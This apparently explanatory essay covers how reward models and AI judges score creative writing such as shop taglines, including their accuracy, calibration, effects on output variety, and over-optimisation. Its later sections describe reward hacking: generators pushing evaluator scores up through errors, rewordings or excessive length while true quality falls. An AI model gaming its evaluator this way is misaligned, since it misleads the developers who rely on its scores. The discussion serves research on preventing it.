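The LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench results are compatible, though the first seem to show that evaluators with a numerical output work for creative writing and the second that they don't. Fein and colleagues trained the LitBench evaluators on votes from the forum that supplied the test, while *Beyond Correctness* tested existing reward models on an unfamiliar task. On unfamiliar texts, the LitBench evaluator scored 52%, almost exactly the average for the existing models.

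DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench but 49% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, and o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. Training can't explain these gaps, because both benchmarks' teams prompted the models without training them. The gaps remain when WritingPreferenceBench is restricted to English fiction, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 41% and o4-mini 56%.

WritingPreferenceBench is harder for these models, possibly because language models wrote all of its texts and a filter removed the worst, while people wrote the LitBench stories. A judge that relies on polish can't choose between two equally polished texts. Fein and colleagues also chose the best of several prompts for their judges, which may have raised their LitBench scores a little.

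Studies disagree about whether written reasoning makes evaluators more accurate. It lowered accuracy on LitBench, where the evaluator that explained its verdicts reached 72% and those that answered directly reached 78%. But that evaluator had learned to copy explanations written by GPT-4.1, which may be a poor way to learn to judge. *UniCreative* reports 80.7% for an evaluator that writes its own critiques, on a test where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 73.1% and numerical evaluators about 78%, the same scores as on LitBench. On pairs judged by experts, Li and colleagues got 68.3% from their largest critique writer and 64.5% from their smallest. Written reasoning seems able to help when developers train it against correct verdicts. But the gain on LitBench-like stories is under three points, which may not justify the extra computation.

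### What a given accuracy is worth

The correlation r between score and true quality, which sets the gain from best-of-n selection, also determines accuracy on randomly drawn pairs if the two are jointly normal. In standard units, the differences between the two texts are:

score difference = X

quality difference = r × X + √(1 − r²) × Y

X and Y are independent normal draws, so a plot of many pairs, with X on one axis and Y on the other, forms a round cloud with its centre at zero. The evaluator is wrong when the two differences have opposite signs. Those pairs lie in two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges contain arccos(r) ÷ π of all pairs, which leaves:

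accuracy = 1 − arccos(r) ÷ π = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Accuracy on random pairs | Correlation with quality | Share of the variation in quality that the score accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 1% |
| 57% | 0.22 | 5% |
| 67% | 0.51 | 26% |
| 78% | 0.77 | 59% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

Meta's advertising evaluator is 57% accurate, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Even with this weak correlation, using the evaluator to pick the best of sixteen candidates would raise expected quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Increasing accuracy from 57% to 64% would nearly double both the correlation and the gain from selection.

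The formula fails for pairs that researchers chose because the gap was clear. If the true qualities of two texts differ by g standard deviations, the evaluator's chance of ranking them correctly is:

accuracy = Φ(r × g ÷ √(2 × (1 − r²)))

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below the given value. In a contest with 6,000 captions of normally distributed quality, the captions in a wide-gap pair differ by about 2.2 standard deviations, and those in a narrow-gap pair by about 0.9. An evaluator with a correlation of 0.5 should get about 82% of the wide-gap pairs and 64% of the narrow-gap pairs right. Zhou and colleagues' model got 82.4% and 63.2%.

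Both results therefore fit a correlation of about 0.5, which would mean 67% agreement on random pairs. Putting 82.4% into the random-pair formula would give 0.85, which would greatly overstate the gains from selection. The estimate of 0.5 is rough, and perhaps a little low, because it treats the contest's ranking as correct. Errors in the ranking would make the real gaps smaller than they look.

The same thing happens when the pairs differ widely in the evaluator's own scores, as in Fein and colleagues' test with crowd workers. The scores of the best and worst of 64 stories should be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If the evaluator matches readers 56.4% of the time on pairs this far apart, its scores have a correlation of only about 0.05 with an individual reader's opinion. The formula for random pairs would give 0.20.

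Ordinary disagreement among the workers can't easily explain such a low figure. If two workers would agree on 54% of random pairs, like the general readers in the study of literary excerpts, an evaluator that predicted their shared opinion perfectly would still have matched individual workers about 90% of the time when comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst. The stories may have been so alike that readers had little shared opinion to predict, in which case no evaluator could have improved the results much by choosing among them.

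The bookshop owner can avoid these complications by having the generator write lines for several briefs, pairing lines from the same brief at random, and asking readers to choose. About 200 pairs, with a different reader for each, are barely enough to distinguish 57% accuracy from guessing.

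## Whether score differences are calibrated, and the effect on variety

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two texts scores higher, but an evaluator's scores also imply how strongly readers prefer one to the other. Taglines A and C scored 1.2 and 0.3, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap of 0.9 into a 71% chance that a reader prefers A. But readers gave both lines 3.9 out of 5, so they would probably split about evenly. *Calibration* is how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match the rates at which people prefer each text. Calibration matters most when a developer trains a generator on the scores, because training responds to the size of a gap as well as its direction.

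An evaluator can rank lines accurately and still be poorly calibrated. Multiplying all its scores by ten leaves its ranking and accuracy unchanged, but a gap of 0.3 becomes a gap of 3, which raises the predicted preference from 57% to 95%. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator is useful. If it gives two evenly matched lines the same score, it is perfectly calibrated for that pair but doesn't help in choosing between them.

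A single pair like A and C can't prove that an evaluator is badly calibrated, so the test needs many pairs. A weather forecaster who says there is a 71% chance of rain isn't wrong every time it stays dry. Likewise, the evaluator may have learned that lines like A usually beat lines like C, and that may be true in general.

### Grouping pairs by predicted preference

To run the test, the bookshop owner collects new pairs of taglines, each written for the same brief and kept out of training. For each pair, the owner works out the implied probability for the higher-scoring line, then asks a reader to choose. The owner groups the pairs by implied probability and compares each group's average with the share of readers who chose the higher-scoring line. In this invented example, 1,000 readers judge one pair each:

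| Implied preference for the higher-scoring line | Pairs | Average implied preference | Readers who chose that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 53% |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 56% |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 61% |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 66% |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 72% |

This evaluator is useful because readers agree with it more often as its confidence rises, but it is overconfident in every group. Across all the pairs, its scores imply 70% agreement, while the actual figure is 59%. In the last group, agreement is 23 points lower than the scores imply. That group has only 100 pairs, but its margin of error is about nine points, far too small to explain the shortfall.

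The calibration check must use individual readers' choices. A panel's majority picks the more popular line more often than a single reader does, so panel verdicts would make a well-calibrated evaluator's predicted probabilities look too close to 50%.

This kind of overconfidence is easy to reduce. Multiplying every score by 0.37 changes the implied preferences in the five groups to about 52%, 56%, 60%, 66% and 75%, all within three percentage points of readers' actual preferences. The ranking doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 59%.

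That correction works on average but can leave individual pairs wrong. It shrinks the gap between A and C from 0.9 to 0.33, which still implies a 58% preference for A. A group can also pass the test when it mixes two kinds of pair. If readers are evenly split on half the pairs and prefer the higher-scoring line 92% of the time in the other half, the group averages 71%. An evaluator whose scores imply 71% for every pair then looks perfectly calibrated.

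Some of the error probably comes from leaving ties out of the training data, which gives an evaluator little chance to learn when two texts should score about the same. The bookshop's developer left out the A–C pair because it was a tie, so nothing in training pulled those two scores together. Zhang and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale, keeping only caption pairs with clearly different ratings.

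### When a wider gap does mean more

The best evidence that score gaps can be informative comes from an evaluator that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on professional writers' edits. They trained it partly on pairs and partly on marks out of 10 for each paragraph before and after editing. The nine writers ranked the evaluator's selections against other versions, and the team checked whether the writers agreed with the evaluator more often when its scores were further apart.

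Writers agreed with the evaluator more often when the score gap was larger. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by 0.5 points or less, 72.2% when the gap was above 1 point, and 80% when it was above 3 points. Overall agreement was 66%. The evaluator agreed more strongly with the majority of the three writers who ranked each set than with individual writers.

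Chakrabarty and colleagues call this evaluator well calibrated, meaning that agreement rises as the score gap widens. This is a weaker definition than the one used here. The scores are estimated marks, not Bradley–Terry scores, and putting them into the Bradley–Terry formula unchanged would give 62% for a gap of 0.5 and 95% for a gap of 3. Multiplying the gaps by about 0.46 first gives 56% and 80%, close to the writers' choices at both ends. A developer training on these scores would need a similar conversion, but the published figures are too coarse to determine it precisely.

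The scores are at least sensitive to small improvements. The team took edited paragraphs, undid all the edits, and restored them one at a time. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. A gap of 0.5, which was barely enough for a professional to prefer the better-scoring version, therefore corresponds to two or three edits.

The result is a little less impressive because of how the team built the sets. They discarded every revision that scored below the first draft, so in two of the three pairs in each set, the evaluator scored a revision above the draft. A writer who just liked edited prose would have agreed with the evaluator on both pairs. If the gaps were widest between the top revision and the draft, some of the rise in agreement may come from this preference for edited prose. The texts were also paragraphs, which give an evaluator much more to judge than a tagline does.

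### Close calls and divided readers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, report a less encouraging result for short open-ended requests. They selected 26,070 real users' questions to a chatbot that have no single right answer. Creative writing was the largest category, at 58%. They include requests for a metaphor about time, a joke about electric vehicles and a two-sentence Google advertisement for a mobile car-cleaning service.

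For 50 of these prompts, the team sorted answers from many language models into 15 clusters and took one from each, so that the answers would differ. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. The team also made ten pairs of answers for each prompt, and 25 people compared each pair, saying whether one answer was strongly or slightly better or the two were similar. In all, 2,296 people provided 31,250 judgements. So many ratings per text are rare, and they show whether everyone finds a text average or some people love it and others hate it.

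The team then scored the same answers in three ways. Six general-purpose reward models scored each answer, and two prompted judges, GPT-4o and an open model called Prometheus, rated it out of 5 using two sets of criteria. The third score was the probability that each of 56 language models assigned to the answer's wording. The team compared these scores with the average human ratings using a correlation, which is 1 when both put the answers in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

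| Source of the score | All 750 answers | Most similar 40%, chosen across all prompts | Most similar 40%, chosen within each prompt | 60 answers that divided raters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models' probabilities | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.27 | 0.34 to 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Prompted judges | 0.31 | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.28 |

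"Most similar" means closest in average human rating. The ranges come from different ways of choosing those answers. The last column uses entropy, which measures how evenly the 25 ratings spread over the five possible marks.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and judges match human judgements less closely when answers are about equally good and when raters disagree. Agreement was also lower on similar pairs: for the six reward models, the average correlation between score gaps and human preferences was 0.20 over all 500 pairs and 0.09 over the 300 pairs that the most raters had called similar. The correlation for GPT-4o's overall judgement fell from 0.24 to 0.18.

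Much of this drop would happen to any imperfect evaluator. A tape measure that is accurate to a centimetre can sort a room of adults by height, but not a room of people who are all within half a centimetre of one another. Statisticians call the effect *restriction of range*. If human ratings and scores are jointly normal with correlation r, and the chosen answers have u times the original spread in human ratings, the expected correlation is:

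new correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Keeping the middle 40% of a normal distribution leaves about 30% of its spread. With r = 0.33, the formula gives 0.10, at the bottom of the range reported for the reward models. For the middle 60% and 80%, it gives 0.16 and 0.23, compared with reported ranges of 0.18 to 0.24 and 0.18 to 0.25. The reward models therefore did about as badly on answers of similar quality as a correlation of 0.33 predicts, with no additional weakness on answers of equal quality.

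The third column supports this reading. When the team picked the most similar answers separately for each prompt, the chosen answers could still vary a lot from one prompt to the next. The reward models' correlation hardly fell under this selection, while the judges' fell to between 0.21 and 0.24.

The evidence on disagreement is also mixed. For the 30 answers with the highest entropy, the reward models' correlation dropped to −0.07, but a correlation based on 30 answers can easily be off by more than 0.3 by chance. The team also measured disagreement as the share of raters who didn't choose the most common mark. For the 30 most divisive answers by that measure, the correlation was 0.38, slightly better than on the full set. Divisive answers also have similar averages, since an answer that gets every mark from 1 to 5 tends to average about 3, and this alone can lower the correlation.

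None of these correlations measures calibration as the bookshop test does, because multiplying every score by 100 would leave the correlations unchanged. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give quite different scores to answers that people like equally, which leads trained generators to overvalue one of them. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the size of those gaps or train a generator to test the effect.

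Their results also don't contradict those for the evaluator trained on edits. Jiang and colleagues selected answers that people rated alike, which lowers agreement for almost any evaluator. Chakrabarty and colleagues grouped pairs by the gap between the evaluator's own scores, which a developer knows before asking any readers. An evaluator can do poorly on answers rated alike and still do well when pairs are grouped by its gaps, provided those gaps tend to be small when readers are nearly tied. The six reward models were also built for general assistant work, while the other evaluator was trained on professionals' edits of the kind of text it was scoring.

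Whatever the cause, a bookshop owner choosing among four decent taglines is in the restricted range, where an evaluator with a modest correlation does little better than chance.

### How a false gap removes a good line

A wrong gap between A and C does little harm if the owner only wants one line, since readers like A just as much. It does more harm in training, where the effect depends on β, the price of moving away from the original generator. If two lines start out equally likely, the ideal trained generator gives the higher-scoring one these shares of their combined output:

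| Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a true tie) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 65% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 86% | 99.99% |

With a score gap of zero, the generator keeps writing both lines at any β. With the false gap of 0.9 and β = 0.1, it writes A about 8,000 times for every C, so readers who would have liked C as much as A almost never see it.

Good calibration alone doesn't prevent the loss of variety. Suppose the score gap of 0.3 between A and B is correct, so 57% of readers prefer A. With β = 1, the trained generator writes A 57% of the time when it writes either, which matches readers' preferences. With β = 0.1, it writes A 95% of the time, although 43% of readers prefer B. Training this strongly makes nearly all the output follow the preference of a slight majority. If the gap is false, the loss is worse because no majority prefers A.

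Some training methods exaggerate small gaps further. GRPO, the method in the earlier worked update, subtracts the group's average from each draft's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four drafts scoring 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 therefore get the same advantages as four scoring 0, 10, 20 and 30, from −1.34 for the worst to +1.34 for the best. Even if the first four are equally good, GRPO pushes the lowest-scoring one down as hard as it would push down a terrible line.

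The loss is also hard to reverse. A line that the generator has almost stopped writing rarely appears in a new group of drafts, so even a corrected evaluator would have few chances to score it.

Selection doesn't change the generator, but it can also keep a good line from reaching the client. In the earlier example with four draws, the shop ended up with C only 0.4% of the time.

### Many brands, one tagline

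A single bookshop might not care, because it needs only one tagline and A is a good one. But the bookshop across the road may use the same tool and get the same line. If a generator chooses equally among twenty good bookshop lines, two shops with the same brief get the same line 5% of the time. This rises to about 90% if training has concentrated 95% of the output on one line.

Readers judge each line by itself, so their ratings can't show that several shops have chosen the same slogan. The choice is sensible for each shop, but when they all make it, passers-by can no longer tell the shops apart by their slogans.

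Even a single advertiser needs more than one tagline, because an advertisement becomes less effective as people see it repeatedly. Jin, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) discuss this problem, called advertising fatigue, in *Toward Improving Coherence and Diversity of Slogan Generation*. They note that advertisers can easily swap in a dozen different pictures, but someone usually has to write each new headline.

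Switching to a different company's model may not add much variety. Jiang and colleagues had 25 language models from several companies write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They converted each answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical. In one example, two metaphors comparing time to a river scored 0.86, while a river metaphor and a tapestry metaphor scored 0.59.

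A single model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. For the prompt asking for a metaphor about time, all 1,250 answers formed two main visible clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

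Advertising copy showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a collection of slim iPhone cases with bold designs. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, although models from the same company are more likely to match.

These figures have no human baseline. Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but two people describing an iPhone case would also use many of the same words, and plenty of people would compare time to a river. The prompts were also short, at most 200 characters, and usually included little about a particular brand. A brief that mentions the bookshop's cat, its 1974 opening and its leaky roof would make coincidental overlap less likely.

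The study also doesn't establish why the models are alike. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text copied from other models as possible causes. Training on similar reward scores could also contribute, for the reasons in the table above, but these results don't show how much.

### Keeping more than one good line

The easiest remedy is to change how the generator picks each token. Jiang and colleagues first sampled from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They then tried *min-p sampling*, which keeps more options when no single token is highly probable, along with a setting that makes improbable tokens much more likely. Extreme repetition fell, but similarity was still above 0.8 in 61% of cases and above 0.7 in 81%.

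Rewording the request may help even less. In the team's examples, three models received several wordings of a request for a time metaphor, such as "compose a metaphor centered around time", and kept comparing time to a river. Mixing models from several companies is also a weak remedy, because their answers were so similar.

A developer can instead specify how the slogans should differ. Jin and colleagues noticed that most slogans in their data were plain noun phrases and not very catchy. They trained their generator with a label for the part of speech of each slogan's first word, so that a user could request one that begins with a verb, for instance. In automatic and human evaluations, their method produced significantly more diverse and catchier slogans than the standard models they compared it with. But it could still give a bookshop "Discover second-hand books" and "Second-hand books to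 discover", which express the same idea with different grammar.

When several brands use the same tool, variety between brands' slogans matters more than variety within one brand's list. Jin and colleagues describe a 2020 Japanese system that addressed this by training the generator to write slogans from which the product description could be reconstructed. "Quality you can trust" would fail this test because it fits a bank as well as a bakery. The system's reported score is based on word overlap with existing slogans, which is a poor measure of distinctiveness.

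Other remedies act on the evaluator and the training. The developer can put ties back into the data with a target of 50% for each side:

loss for a tie = −½ ln P(A preferred) − ½ ln P(C preferred)

If a panel splits evenly between taglines A and C, the developer can train the evaluator on both preferences, each with a weight of one half. The loss for the pair is then lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. At the current gap of 0.9 it is 0.79, so training would pull the scores together. If the panel split 57 to 43 on another pair, the developer can use those shares as the weights, and the evaluator learns how strong the preference is as well as its direction. Closer scores for near-ties help preserve variety, because they give the text generator less reason to favor one tagline over the other. A higher β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model, also preserves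 variety, but quality improves less.

The most direct approach is to include variety in the training reward. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, where training favours texts that differ from the others written for the same prompt.

A simple version for the bookshop shows why this could protect C. Suppose the generator writes eight drafts, C and seven near-copies of A. Any two near-copies are 0.1 apart, and C is 0.5 from each of them. C's average distance from the other drafts is then 0.5, and each near-copy's is about 0.16. If the program adds three times this average to the evaluator's score, C gets 0.3 + 1.5 = 1.8 and each near-copy gets 1.2 + 0.47 = 1.67, so training encourages C despite the false gap in the evaluator's scores.

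The bonus shrinks as C becomes more common. If the generator wrote four copies of each line, A and C would have the same average distance, and A would lead by 0.9 again. The bonus offsets A's lead when C makes up about one draft in six. C no longer disappears, though its share is still below the half that readers' ratings would justify.

A bonus for being different also rewards nonsense. Suppose a meaningless line replaces C among the eight drafts, with a score of −0.5 and a distance of 0.9 from every copy of A. It would get −0.5 + 2.7 = 2.2, while each copy of A would get 1.84. The developer therefore needs a minimum standard that a draft must meet to earn any bonus, and an evaluator good enough to enforce it.

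The distance measure can also fail. In examples from Jiang and colleagues, two metaphors that both call time a river had a similarity of 0.69, while a river metaphor and a tapestry metaphor had a similarity of 0.66. A generator trained on that measure could get almost as much reward for rewording an old idea as for finding a new one.

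## Why higher scores can mean worse text

A generator that can earn a novelty bonus by rewording old ideas can exploit an evaluator's score in the same way. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a score so hard that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. The bookshop's evaluator was wrong about D from the start, so training on its scores was bound to go badly. The more worrying claim is that an evaluator that ranks ordinary lines well can also lead a generator to worse ones. The argument has five steps:

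1. An evaluator's score is a text's true quality plus an error.
2. Choosing high scores therefore also chooses high errors.
3. A trained generator can reach texts unlike any that readers rated.
4. The evaluator's errors may be larger on those texts.
5. So quality can fall while the score rises.

### What chance errors can do

The opening step is true by definition, because the error is whatever remains after subtracting quality from the score. Everything else depends on how the errors behave. The simplest assumption is that they follow a normal distribution and have nothing to do with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that quality then accounts for a fixed share of any lead in score:

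expected quality above average = score above average × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, as in the earlier best-of-n examples. If quality has a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 3, and on average a quarter of any lead in score reflects higher quality.

| Candidates | Top score, above average | Part due to quality | Part due to error |
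|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.51 | 1.54 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 10,000 | 7.70 | 1.93 | 5.78 |

Choosing the highest score favors lines that the evaluator overrated by chance. The error in the winning score grows with every row, but so does the quality of the winning line. An owner who took the scores at face value would be disappointed by the line picked from 10,000 candidates, but it would still be better than the line picked from 100.

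### Two routes to a decline

Rare but very large errors can make the chosen line worse as the number of candidates grows, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 lines in 1,000 exactly right and adds 10 points to the other one, regardless of its quality. It would rank 99.9% of random pairs correctly. With 16 candidates, there is an overrated line among them only 1.6% of the time, and the chosen line is on average 1.7 standard deviations better than a random one. With 100 candidates, the average gain rises to 2.3 standard deviations. With 1,000, there is at least one overrated line 63% of the time, and the average gain falls to 1.4.

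The general version of this problem involves *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, when quality has a much lighter tail. It proves that as the required score rises, the expected quality of the texts that reach it returns to the generator's original average, because extreme scores almost always come from large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates cases where further optimisation is useless from cases where it does harm, and proves that the tail of the error determines which occurs.

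Real evaluators may not have such tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open general-purpose evaluator, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and found that the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. By their figures, a generator that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13 from the original. These results are a reason to look for another cause, though the evidence is indirect because they measured scores rather than errors, and a sample of 16,000 can easily miss the one text in a million that matters.

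That cause could be errors that depend on the text. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator is exactly right about lines more than 1 standard deviation from the average, good or bad, but adds a random error to the middling ones, with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Even so, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling lines, because no other lines have errors. Lines that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. For lines above 2 the average is 0.57, and for lines above 3 it is 0.34. (The paper puts the eventual limit at 0. It should be 1, the top of the middling range, but the decline before that is real.)

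*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that dependence between error and quality does not change the nature of the effect when tails are light. This result must rest on narrower assumptions or a different measure of harm, because the example above has light tails and still produces a decline.

When an evaluator is used to train a generator, its accuracy probably depends most on how similar a text is to the ones readers rated. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the rated texts, so an evaluator may learn that longer is always better. It could judge every rated text correctly and still reward a generator for writing far too much. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

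The argument depends on its third and fourth steps, and neither is guaranteed. A generator might find high-scoring texts among familiar ones, and an evaluator might have learned something that also holds for unfamiliar texts. Whether quality falls therefore has to be measured.

### The OpenAI measurement of 2022

Tracking a decline with human readers takes many judgements because each change in quality is small, so Gao and colleagues used a large evaluator instead of people. This "gold" evaluator, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, had 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the team trained smaller evaluators, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller evaluators and tracked the gold score.

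The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small evaluators' own scores kept climbing. The team found that simple curves fitted the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, they are:

best-of-n selection: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here a sets the early rate of improvement and b sets how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = a ÷ 2b. The table uses invented values, with a = 1 and two different values of b:

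| Candidates | KL divergence | Gold gain, b = 0.2 | Gold gain, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

With the smaller b, the peak is so flat that a developer could overshoot it by a factor of forty and lose little of the gain. With the larger b, the gain peaks at about 43 candidates, and most of it is gone by 60,000. The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

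Larger evaluators reached higher peaks, and a and b changed smoothly with size. More ratings also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, evaluators of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A small business that pays for a few hundred ratings may therefore see little benefit, though the threshold could be different for a narrow task such as taglines.

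A generator with 6 billion weights started with better texts than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further than selection did for the same gain, so the safe distance differs between the two methods. The methods looked more alike when the team compared them by the small evaluator's score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold peak. The team attributes the decline in the gold score mainly to unfamiliar texts, since the score would have kept rising with chance errors alone.

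These results may not carry over to taglines. The prompts covered a broad range of instructions, not creative writing in particular, and the gold evaluator was a model, not a group of human readers. It belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the small evaluators, so they may make the same mistakes. If both overrate the same kind of phrase, the experiment counts that phrase as good writing, and human readers would notice a decline sooner. The gold evaluator also labelled every pair without noise, while readers of creative text often disagree.

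### Measurements since then

Mathematics needs no gold model, because a program can check the answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a general-purpose evaluator to pick among answers to school-level maths problems. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates and then fell, although the generator never changed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on those problems. Selection alone can therefore over-optimise, by finding the odd texts that a generator occasionally produces.

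The theory in Huang and colleagues' paper explains how bad this can get. Best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely as before, so it can't raise the average squared error by more than a factor of n:

typical error on chosen texts ≤ √n × typical error on ordinary texts

An evaluator that is usually off by 0.1 points could be off by 0.4 on the highest-scoring of 16 candidates and by a full point on the highest-scoring of 100. The error grows far more slowly with n, the number of candidates, if errors are independent and normally distributed. But the team proves that cases close to the upper limit exist, so no guarantee based only on an evaluator's average error can rule out a decline in quality at large n. More candidates also make it more likely that a very good one is among them, and the best n balances this benefit against the larger error.

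Both papers measure average quality. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often a selected text would win a direct comparison, which is closer to how readers judge taglines. Best-of-n can still over-optimise by this measure, and they propose a variant that provably does not.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a developer can usefully optimise with a given number of ratings. They derive an upper limit:

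largest possible gain = σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of rated pairs, and p the share of texts that would suit a new brief. The reasoning behind the second term is simple. M pairs contain at most 2M texts, and about 2pM of those suit the brief. Even someone who knew the exact quality of each one could do no better than pick the best of them. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the ratings contain no information that could justify moving further.

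To test this, the team used a gold evaluator with 70 billion weights and trained small evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew very slowly, in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If that curve continued, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern held when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, which is reassuring for creative text.

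This gold standard is still a model, though a much larger one, and only 8 of the 128 test prompts were marked as creative writing. The theory also assumes that quality follows a normal distribution. Of the four prompts the team checked, the one about motivational stories departed most from that assumption, with a long tail of bad texts and a short tail of good ones. If taglines are similar, searching for an outstanding line may help less than the formula implies.

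Training without a separate evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and related methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and Aouad and colleagues describe the result as the same rise and fall.

### Keeping the generator close to home

The KL penalty is the standard defence. If errors are larger on unfamiliar texts, penalising the generator for moving away from familiar ones should help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the penalty only slowed that movement. At any given distance from the original generator, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the small evaluator's score was higher with it. Stopping the training early would have given the same benefit. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

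Heavy-tailed errors would defeat the KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1 in t³. A generator could produce texts with errors above 1,000 once in every 1,000 attempts, which would raise its average score by at least a point with a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If it instead produced errors above a million once in every million attempts, the score would still rise by at least a point, but the divergence would drop to about 0.00003. In both cases, the other texts would be no better than before. With normal errors, the same strategy requires a larger divergence as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if future evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty can't be relied on to contain them.

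Huang and colleagues use a stricter penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*. It averages the ratio between new and old probabilities where the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so making a rare text common costs far more. The ideal probabilities become:

new probability = original probability × (score − λ) ÷ β, or zero if that is negative

λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.1, the ridiculous tagline from the earlier example went from one attempt in 1,000 to almost every attempt. With the chi-squared penalty and the same β, the ideal generator writes it about 2% of the time. The team applies this during selection, by accepting candidates at random with a probability that rises with their score. On the maths problems, accuracy held up with large n where ordinary best-of-n fell.

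No penalty of this kind would have helped in the bookshop example, because D was already familiar, making up a quarter of the generator's output before training. With β = 0.1, training raises D's share to 88% even under the chi-squared penalty.

*From Curiosity to Caution* lowers a candidate's score when the text looks unlike typical answers. It trains a second model to predict the evaluator's internal features on ordinary texts, and treats a bad prediction as a sign that the text is unfamiliar. On the maths problems, accuracy kept improving as n increased. But a client may be paying for a tagline because it is unlike the usual ones, and this method will tend to penalise originality along with errors.

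It is hard to know when to stop training early, because the evaluator's score keeps rising after quality has peaked. The developer has to save copies of the generator during training and ask readers to compare their output with the original's. If the true win rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, it takes about 800 judgements of each copy for the difference to reach two standard errors. Selection has the same problem, and Huang and colleagues point out that the best number of candidates may be impossible to know, especially for an individual prompt. A rough answer is good enough where the peak is as flat as in the b = 0.2 column above.

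### Improving the evaluator instead

A developer can also train several evaluators and average their scores, so that some of their errors cancel out. For k equally good evaluators whose errors have a correlation of ρ with one another:

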